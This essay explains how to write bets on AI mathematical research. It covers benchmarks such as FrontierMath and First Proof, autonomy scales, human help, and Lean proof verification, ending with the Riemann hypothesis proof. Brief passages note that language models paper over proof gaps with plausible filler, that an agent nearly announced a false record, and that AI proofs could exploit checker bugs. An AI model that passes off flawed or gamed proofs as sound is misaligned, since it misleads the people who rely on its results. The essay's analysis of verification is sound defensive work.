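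A model that solves one of these problems has done something new rather than matched an answer on file. But the method works only for problems that ask for a specific object or algorithm, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to these. It also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. If the figure is 40%, a perfect system could solve only 30 of the 50 problems. Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it and reports no percentage scores, so people have to bet on particular problems or on how many are solved by a certain date.

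The list of problems keeps changing. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows that Epoch AI dropped one problem in March 2026 because a solution would not have been worth publishing. It dropped three more in July, two because their verifiers were unreliable and one because it was not notable enough. Epoch AI has also changed what counts as an AI solution. In August it credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23 because the solvers could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases, applied it to several problems, and suggested treating them as AI solutions wherever a yes-or-no answer was needed. The winner of a bet that relied on Epoch AI's verdict could therefore have changed within a month without any new mathematics.

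FrontierMath Erdős, released in autumn 2026, is closer to what a bettor needs. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his site, requiring that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the format also works for problems that don't ask for a checkable object. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the others solved none.

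A few weeks later, by October 29, 17 of the 68 problems on the same list had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A sceptic who bet that no model would reach 10% on the benchmark would have been right about the published scores but badly wrong about the state of AI mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* had warned that a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money trying to write it in Lean, which is one reason for such a gap.

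### Sealed problems

First Proof, a project started by eleven mathematicians, uses questions that its contributors have answered but not published. This guarantees that an answer exists and that no model can have memorised it. On February 6, 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten such questions with encrypted answers, which they planned to release a week later. The questions came from their own research, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. Many were lemmas (intermediate steps in a longer argument) that were too minor to publish separately. In the organizers' trials, the best public models struggled with many of the ten questions when given one attempt.

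Anyone could take part, and the organizers set no formal grading scheme. OpenAI published its attempts on February 14 and, after hearing from experts, believed that at least five were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). Google DeepMind counted six of its own system's answers as correct, though the experts it consulted disagreed about one. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some answers were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had guided the AI. People betting on "at least six of ten" would have had no agreed way to settle the bet. They would also have needed a rule requiring the AI's answers, or a digital fingerprint of them, to be posted before the organizers published theirs.

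The second round, in June, had much stricter rules. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran every test themselves. They accepted only models that the public could use by May 28, either alone or inside a harness, which is software that calls a model many times and checks its work. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return written proofs, with no further human contact. Thirty experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts graded each answer.

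The editors gave each answer one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as a pass. The organizers told referees who were unsure whether an error was minor to ask themselves if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how badly it was written or referenced.

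Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. By the editors' verdicts, ProofCouncil, an academic harness built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, passed six. GPT-5.5 Pro alone and a harness from UCLA passed five each, and a harness from Princeton passed one. ProofCouncil returned nothing for the sixth problem because OpenAI's service failed during the run. The organizers thought it would plausibly have solved that problem, since GPT-5.5 Pro did so alone, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gave the best score as "six or seven". The service failure could have decided a bet on whether any single system would pass seven problems.

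The proofs that passed varied considerably in originality. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting the contributor's own published proof of a related result, sometimes almost line by line. On the fifth, ProofCouncil found a proof that differed from the human one and also gave a slightly stronger result. The organizers had tried the candidate problems on several models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the ten they chose. Pass rates on this set therefore probably understate how often AI could prove an ordinary unpublished lemma.

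In October, First Proof (2026) reported third-round results in which ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten problems and Astra alone solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The grading had changed again, with referees scoring correctness from −1 to 1 and an average of at least 0.5 counting as correct. A wrong answer could lose points while a blank one scored zero, and Anthropic's entry declined five of the problems, as *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, since the problems and scoring differed. A bet on the round planned for January 2027 should therefore set its own pass mark, because the definition of "correct" may change again.

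First Proof is better evidence of research ability than an Olympiad medal, because its problems come from research and experts read the proofs. But it tests only the last stage of research. Somebody else has already chosen the question, set up the definitions and found that a short proof exists, so a system could score ten out of ten without being able to do any of that. Conversely, a system built for long projects could do badly on ten problems in 24 hours.

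### Three problems out of five

Litt wanted his bet to be about a repeatable ability, but nobody said how many successes that required. Suppose the bettors agree on five problems and require the AI to solve at least three. If it solves each with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The three terms are the chances of solving exactly three, exactly four and all five problems. There are ten ways to choose three problems from five, and five ways to choose four. For *p* = 0.2 the terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, which add up to about 6%. The table compares this rule with two others.

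| Success rate per problem | At least 1 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | At least 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 97% |

If one success is enough, a system that usually fails will probably pass. The 3-of-5 rule stops most such systems, but a system that solves half of the problems has only an even chance of passing, so bettors who want such a system to pass reliably need a lower threshold. Using ten problems instead of five separates weak systems from strong ones better, but takes roughly twice as much computing and referees' time.

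These figures hold only if the bettors fix the problems before anyone knows the results. Suppose a company runs a system with a 20% success rate on 20 problems and then presents five of them as the test. The company can pass if the system solves at least three of the 20. The chance of that is about 79%, compared with 6% if the five were fixed in advance. In First Proof's second round, GPT-5.5 Pro passed on five problems and failed on five, so someone choosing five problems afterwards could report a score of either five out of five or zero out of five.

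Choosing among systems has a similar effect. If ten companies each entered a system with a 20% success rate, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed a 3-of-5 test would be about 45%. Christiano's rule that any one of a hundred companies could win the bet allowed this kind of luck, though he did not let a single company try a hundred times.

Independence is a strong assumption. Seven of Bloom's 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are different, and he acknowledges that one new insight might settle all seven. If five problems all depended on one idea, and a system had a 20% chance of finding it, the system would pass 20% of the time instead of the 6% expected if the problems were independent. Bettors can reduce this risk by taking problems from different fields. They should also have someone with no stake in the bet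 draw the problems at random from an agreed pool, and decide in advance whether a crash counts as a failure. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs (2026)* tests models on conjectures randomly sampled from recent papers.

The choice of problem pool can matter more than the rule for passing. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's third batch and about 3% of Bloom's conjectures, where it also had to write its proofs in Lean on a $300 budget. At those rates, it would pass a test that requires solving at least three of five problems about 84% of the time on problems like First Proof's, and about once in 4,000 tries on problems like Bloom's.

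## How much human help the bet allows

Someone has to tell an AI system what to work on, so no result is entirely free of human involvement. First Proof's organizers chose and stated the problems, but few people would give them partial credit for the AI's proofs on that basis. Most would if the organizers had also suggested the methods. An autonomy clause has to distinguish between these cases, and the words "without human help" are too vague to do so. People can contribute at several points, and the clause should cover each of them.

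| Where people can help | What the clause must state |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Who chooses it, and whether they may first see what the AI can solve |
| Writing the prompt | Whether it may contain anything beyond the problem and the form of the answer |
| Suggesting a method | Whether anyone may name a technique, a useful paper or a promising earlier attempt |
| Picking among outputs | How many attempts the AI gets, and whether a person may choose which one to submit |
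| Checking | Whether experts' comments may go back to the AI |
| Repairing | Which errors a person may correct, from a misprint to a missing step |
| Writing up | Whether a person may write the paper, and what they may add |

Requiring the AI to choose its own problem makes a bet much harder to win. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an attempt in October 2026 in which a research agent had to find an open problem whose best known result a program could check, then improve on that result. Nobody intervened. The first run took under two hours, cost $9.86 and produced a code (in the coding-theory sense) with 223 words, which only tied the public record. The agent had at first taken the record to be 215 and would have announced a discovery if its own audit had not found the newer codes. The developers then changed the software to search more widely for existing records, and two further runs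 also ended without a claim. A strict clause would have to specify whether people may make such changes between attempts.

Prompts can help even when they contain no mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get over its initial doubts, and without the second request there would have been no result. A bettor who wants to allow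 such prompts could permit any message that a timer could have sent. Writing "keep going" only when the work looks promising gives more help than that.

The first round of First Proof shows how a simple clause can fail. According to The Sociable, its rules required all mathematical ideas to come from the AI. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. They also asked it to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts, passed work between it and ChatGPT, and picked the best of a few attempts at some problems. Choosing which strategy to retry takes mathematical judgment, and a request to expand one step shows the model where a reader suspects a gap. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called the prompting "rule-breaking", though OpenAI could argue that it kept to the rule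 because the strategies were the model's own.

The amount of human help can vary within a single paper. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), which concerns what one component of language models can compute, lists every human intervention. The agent received a prompt stating the problem and what would count as a complete answer, and it proved its theorems without further help. People then selected which theorems to keep, checked that the Lean versions had the intended meaning and tidied the code. They also decided to look for an explicit counterexample, which the agent had not found on its own. The agent produced a 128-bit example after a one-line request and got it down to ten bits after several more. If a bet is about a paper, the clause on human help should say whether it applies to the main theorem or to everything in the paper.

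### The Aletheia scale and the coauthor test

Bettors can use an existing autonomy scale instead of writing their own. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposed one with three levels for results from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which one part writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. The paper rates the importance of a result separately, so a trivial theorem can still count as fully autonomous.

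| Level | Meaning | Example | Who did what |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People supply the core mathematics | A time bound for algorithms that plan under uncertainty | People proved a bound that was good enough; Aletheia found a sharper one |
| C, collaboration | Both contribute something essential | Inequalities about arrangements of particles on a network | Aletheia supplied an outline and key ideas; two mathematicians worked out the proof |
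| A, essentially autonomous | AI supplies the core mathematics without essential human intervention | Formulas for "eigenweights", constants in arithmetic geometry | People asked about three families of cases in turn and wrote the paper; Aletheia did all the mathematics |

The levels measure how much of a paper the AI contributed, which can differ from how impressive the contribution was. In the Level H example, Aletheia's bound was better than any that the mathematicians or other AI systems had found. The paper is still Level H because the bound was a small part of it and, in the view of Feng and colleagues, the human authors could have managed without it. In the Level C example, the AI supplied the strategy and people did the detailed work, including the rigorous proof, which reverses the usual division of labour. A clause that only banned hints to the AI would still allow this paper.

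Level A is also more permissive than it sounds. People may pose the question, sort through many candidate solutions, correct minor inaccuracies and write the final paper. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems, and it returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them conclusively, and found that 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Several of those were already in the literature. Feng and colleagues put the new solutions at Level A, which reasonably describes how each proof came about. But a bettor who uses Level A as the standard still needs a separate limit on attempts.

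Other bets use looser tests. Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4* is a bet on how long it will take, after a model does well on three older benchmarks, for an AI to be first or joint first author of a published mathematics paper. Its creator would also accept a human author's statement that they would have named the AI as a coauthor if it were human, or that they could not have obtained the result without it. The second statement could be true of a Level H paper, because Feng and colleagues use that level when talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, even if the research might not have happened otherwise. Another alternative on the Manifold page is stricter than Level A in one respect, because the AI must have contributed significantly to deciding what to prove.

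Taken literally, though, authorship is a poor test. The mathematicians who worked with Aletheia believed that only a person can be accountable for a paper, so they left it off the author list even when it had done all the mathematics. The eigenweights paper would therefore not have counted in a bet on an AI being listed as an author, even though it is about as autonomous as a result on this scale can be.

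### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

In the announcement of the proof, which Zvi quotes, Levent Alpöge is unusually open about who did what. Alpöge chose the problem, having hoped since childhood to work on it. Alpöge also reports setting the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a toy setting, a simpler problem with some of the same features. Alpöge then guided the work to a comparable situation for the real problem, after which, by this account, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge.

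The announcement gives one example of Claude's contribution. In the 20th century, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum over prime numbers and their powers up to X, or a thousand steps if X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians and wrote that there were tens of such moments. Alpöge also admitted to having little command of the theory used in the later stages and to relying on Claude's summaries of those parts.

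Claude compiled the published timeline. It begins on October 6, 2026, with an OpenAI result that Alpöge recognised as a version of Stepanov's argument without multiplicity, and ends on November 16 with the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. By October 20 the work had switched permanently to a particular sum over primes. The early entries give ideas and dates but mostly omit who had each idea, so the timeline is less useful to a resolver than Alpöge's description.

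Suppose three pairs of people had bet on the Riemann hypothesis, each with a different wording. "AI and a mathematician will prove it together" is clearly true, and on the Aletheia scale the proof looks like Level C. "AI will prove it unaided" is false, because Alpöge steered the work towards the idea that succeeded. The third pair, who wrote only "AI will prove it", would have a dispute that newspapers would not settle. The headline of Forshaw (2026), *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, credits AI with the proof, while the summary credits an Anthropic employee using an AI tool. Kanjilal (2026), in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, wrote that Alpöge solved the problem using Claude.

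Alpöge's account also matters for Besiroglu's Manifold market, where an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been enough for YES. If "autonomous" means Level A, this proof does not qualify, and traders who held NO have the better argument. Those who held YES could reply that Claude did the hardest steps. That may well be true, but Claude still did not produce the proof alone.

### Evidence that nobody helped

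All of this depends on believing Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Feng and colleagues point out that AI developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate what their systems do, and that mathematicians now have one too, because crediting an AI brings publicity. Testimony settled an earlier case. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that some people believed an AI proof had relied on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant it wasn't "autonomous". Kevin Barreto explained that nobody had supplied one, and the problem was recorded as the first Erdős problem that AI had solved autonomously, with no earlier solution known. Barreto was in a position to know, but a bettor might want more than one person's word.

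Marking an AI's answers does not show how much human help it had. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that after AI systems attempted the 2025 Olympiad, its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate whether there had been "any human involvement". The same difficulty arose with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. The news site TNW described the company's assurances about that episode as specific and on the record, but impossible to verify from outside. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit urged mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document which agents and training data it had used, what prompts it had given and when.

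Companies have published several kinds of records. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* provides a timeline and passages that the company chose from Claude's reasoning. Feng and colleagues give each of three papers a "human-AI interaction card" that lists who did what, in order, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. For Claude's August result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic released detailed transcripts. A bettor should ask for a full transcript, because a resolver can search it for human hints.

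Even a complete transcript of the successful run may not show human help. Suppose a proof has five points at which the model must choose a direction, and it chooses correctly half the time. Working alone, it gets through all five with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If a mathematician watches and restarts the model from the last good point whenever it goes wrong, each choice takes two tries on average, so the model finishes after about ten short attempts. The final transcript includes nothing from the mathematician and looks the same as one from a lucky unaided run. To rule this out, the resolver needs a log of every run, including the abandoned ones, and has to trust that the log is complete.

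The best way to address the worry about hidden guidance, which a trader raised on Besiroglu's market, is to have the company repeat the result while outsiders watch. In the same example, the system could get three observed runs and need one success to pass. A system that depended on hidden steering would then pass about 9% of the time, while one with a true success rate of 80% would pass more than 99% of the time. A system that had been lucky would probably fail too, even though nobody had been dishonest. That doesn't matter if the bet is about a repeatable ability, as Litt understood his to be.

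A repeat is less helpful for a bet on a named theorem, because it shows what the system can do now and the bettors need to know what happened the first time. The published proof may also have reached the model through the internet or its training data. The observers should therefore use the original version of the model without internet access, or give it a new problem of similar difficulty that the laboratory did not choose. First Proof's second round is a good template for such a test. Harvard FAS reports that academic institutes, foundations, Anthropic and OpenAI helped cover its costs, and that the two companies gave their money without conditions.

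The bettors should also agree on who pays for a repeat. Besiroglu and Litt had staked $1,000 between them on a paper that might cost $100,000 to produce, so neither would have had a financial reason to pay for a second one. The company may also refuse to take part. In that case, a sensible rule is that the resolver decides from the published records, with the burden of proof on whoever says the AI worked alone.

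### Unreleased models and custom software

A company is most likely to refuse access when the model is unreleased. The AI Architect notes that anyone could check OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 line by line, but nobody outside the company could run the model behind them. Excluding unreleased models would avoid the problem, but it would also exclude some of the best evidence about what AI can do. In First Proof's first round, an unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five of the ten problems and public models solved two, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. A bet on whether AI would solve half of them would have depended on whether unreleased models counted. A compromise is to count an unreleased model only if the company allows an observed run or releases the model within, say, six months.

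Custom software can matter as much as the model. Feng and colleagues gave the prompts behind their papers to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model as Aletheia but not its separate steps for checking and revising. With a similar total amount of computing, Deep Think failed on all three prompts for the eigenweights paper. It solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, but used about twice as much computing per problem. Google DeepMind's best example of autonomous research would therefore not have counted toward a bet that a model would derive the eigenweights without extra software.

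Most bettors should allow such software, since mathematicians will use it too. The risk is that it contains mathematical advice. An instruction to look for errors in the model's own proof would work on any problem, but an instruction to try theta lifts is a hint from the programmer. An expert would have to read the software to tell these apart, and the company might not permit that. It is simpler to require the developers to freeze the software before they learn what the problem is.

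## Establishing that a proof is correct

An AI's proof must be correct to win a bet, however little help the AI received. Experts and programs such as Lean can both check whether a proof is correct, but they differ in speed, cost and the mistakes they miss.

Checking a proof by reading it is slow, because a great proof can run to hundreds of pages and experts may need months of explanation before they trust it, as Fortune (2026) notes. Experts can also miss errors at first. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, people briefly believed it was complete, but it had a gap that took him another year to fix, according to Live Science. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, describes human proofs as full of tacit assumptions that readers fill in from their field's shared background. Specialists can usually tell which gaps in a colleague's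 proof are harmless. This is harder with language models, because they tend to cover gaps with plausible-sounding filler, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune.

Experts can read a proof quickly when enough of them are interested. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. One paper proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had worked through the argument within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But this was the most important result in the release, and two of its readers had pioneered some of the techniques it used. Most of the other papers were unlikely to attract such readers.

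OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the 722 came with some Lean code, but none of the three did. This is only weak evidence that Lean made a difference, because if errors were equally likely in every paper, all three would lack Lean code about 17% of the time. The cause was a sign error, and if a single mistake ran through all three papers, the chance is closer to 55%. The small number of withdrawals also doesn't show that the other papers are sound, since readers may not have found all the errors yet.

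A computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply. Writing the formal proof used to be the hard part, but AI has made it much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. When machine checking goes wrong, the most likely reason is that the computer has checked a proof of something other than the intended theorem.

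### A statement and its proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after the `:=`. The command `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", makes Lean work out both sides and check that they are the same. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, Lean rejects the proof.

Lean also rejects inadequate proofs of true statements. It accepts `rfl` as a proof that *n* + 0 = *n* for every whole number *n*, because this is part of how Lean defines addition. It does not accept `rfl` for 0 + *n* = *n*, which needs a proof by induction showing that the equation holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for a number, it holds for the next.

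Lean turns commands like `rfl` into a fully explicit proof, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks each step. The check does not rely on trust in whoever wrote the commands, so it works the same way for an AI's proof as for a person's. Longer proofs use earlier theorems and definitions, many of them in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

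On November 12, 2026, Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a guide for people who read that claim about a proof. It recommends asking four questions, especially if an AI wrote the code.

**Does the formal statement match the theorem?** The post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. The real theorem requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive. Lean's whole numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 is a counterexample. Lean compiles this false statement without an error, although it would reject any attempted proof of it.

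A Lean expert can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

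The Lean code for a paper sometimes omits the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than that.

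**Does the code compile?** Compiling makes Lean process every file, which can require a large computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

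**Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** An author can leave a gap in a proof with `sorry`, or add a false assumption as a new axiom. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier results. A normal proof uses at most three: `propext` (two statements that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can choose an element from any non-empty collection) and `Quot.sound` (one can treat equivalent objects as equal). If `sorryAx` also appears, the proof or an earlier result it uses has a gap.

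The report cannot detect a misleading statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the whole numbers and then prove a theorem that only looks like Fermat's. To catch this, the person checking the proof writes the statement in a separate "challenge" file that uses only trusted definitions. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and tests whether it proves exactly the statement in the challenge file.

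Independent checkers can catch a proof that exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. They are separate programs that apply the same logical rules to the exported proof, so a proof that gets past a mistake in one program should fail in another that does not share it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends using comparator with these checkers for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, and it puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. A bet for money seems similar enough to a prize competition to justify the same care.

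### The bugs of 2026

The last question became urgent in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted the disproof.

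de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof depended on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had a different flaw that let the same expression through. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after the report.

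Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system, was unimpressed by the idea of a second checker. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught such an error after it had passed the main kernel. Two days later, de Moura partly answered him by reporting that an OpenAI employee using a cybersecurity AI had found more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they do not show that nanoda had ever stopped a false proof in ordinary use. They do suggest that someone trying to cheat would usually need one proof that exploits flaws in both programs.

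Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text. The bug affected every stable release up to 4.33.1 and made Lean display its usual check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with proofs of their own reliability. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. It has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. A fault in Lean's compiler could still affect it, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, as con-ron. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a single command that runs both, along with Lean's official kernel and two older checkers.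 This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. But a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different authors and designs.

AI systems do not seem to have used such bugs to cheat so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

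### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, 2026 in a four-page note (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), alongside the 17 million lines of Lean. Specialists would have needed a very long time to read the code, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

The formal statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already had one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It says that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, unless *s* is one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function is undefined and Lean has to assign it a value. Nobody could accuse Alpöge or Anthropic of choosing a convenient wording, because the statement was public before the proof.

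Compiling the code took more effort. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of checks at MIT, which shows that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Dozens of other people also compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

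Sutherland's axiom report listed only the three standard axioms. To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a file containing Mathlib's statement and importing nothing else. Comparator and a separate comparison tool in con-leche both found that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

Several checkers then went through the exported proof, which is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (individual definitions and theorems) in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. These checks mattered because Sutherland had compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, the last stable release with the text bug that Ilunga described. Nanoda is written in Rust, and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with a later release of Lean, so neither check relied on that version.

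Some checkers gave inconclusive results at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 returned no verdict on the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. The newer con-leche did support it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit in five of the 175,187 files, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A bettor who did not want to pay could have called either result a failed check.

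Human readers were much further behind. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft, written with AI help, that explains the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The November 22 version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and does not fully prove any of them. On November 25, a group at Anthropic released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run by Rubinstein.

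### Writing the formal statement into a bet

Bettors can use Comparator's challenge file as the central term of a bet. They write the theorem in Lean on the day they make the bet, and the believer wins if someone later supplies a proof that passes Comparator's check. They could agree on the following for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Statement | A proof of Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, or of its negation, using the definitions in a named version of Mathlib |
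| Record | Both sides keep the challenge file and its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file |
| Software | A named release of Lean; later releases also count if the definitions still mean the same thing |
| Axioms | Only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` |
| Checkers | Lean's kernel, nanoda and con-leche, each in its newest stable version when the check takes place |
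| No verdict | A crash, time-out or unsupported feature is not a rejection, and either side may run the check again |
| Faulty statement | If a named expert finds that the file does not express the Riemann hypothesis, the expert corrects it and nobody wins on the faulty version |

The bettors should fix the meaning of the statement but use up-to-date checkers. Lean has a new release every month, and code for one release often fails to compile in another, so a proof from 2030 would probably not run on the 2026 version of Lean. Old versions also keep their bugs. Suppose two people had bet on the Collatz conjecture in early July 2026 and agreed to use only the current versions of Lean's kernel and nanoda to check proofs. Both checkers would have accepted Kumar's false disproof.

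Bettors should also allow all three standard axioms, even if they expect a proof to need fewer. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line proof that used two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, with no change to the file. A bet that permitted only the first two could have had a different winner depending on the release. The limit of three does exclude some legitimate proofs. Certain commands let Lean run a long calculation as compiled code and assume the answer is right. This adds an axiom, and independent checkers cannot verify that step. Bettors who choose a problem that may need a huge calculation should decide in advance whether to accept such proofs.

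With these terms in place, the greatest remaining risk is that the bettors formalized the wrong statement. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the other checks, and running a second program will probably reveal a bug in the first. But none of the programs checks whether the challenge file states what the bettors meant. In a bet on the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the believer could have won with a one-line disproof using zeros. If the bet had counted only a proof, the believer could never have won, because the faulty version is false.

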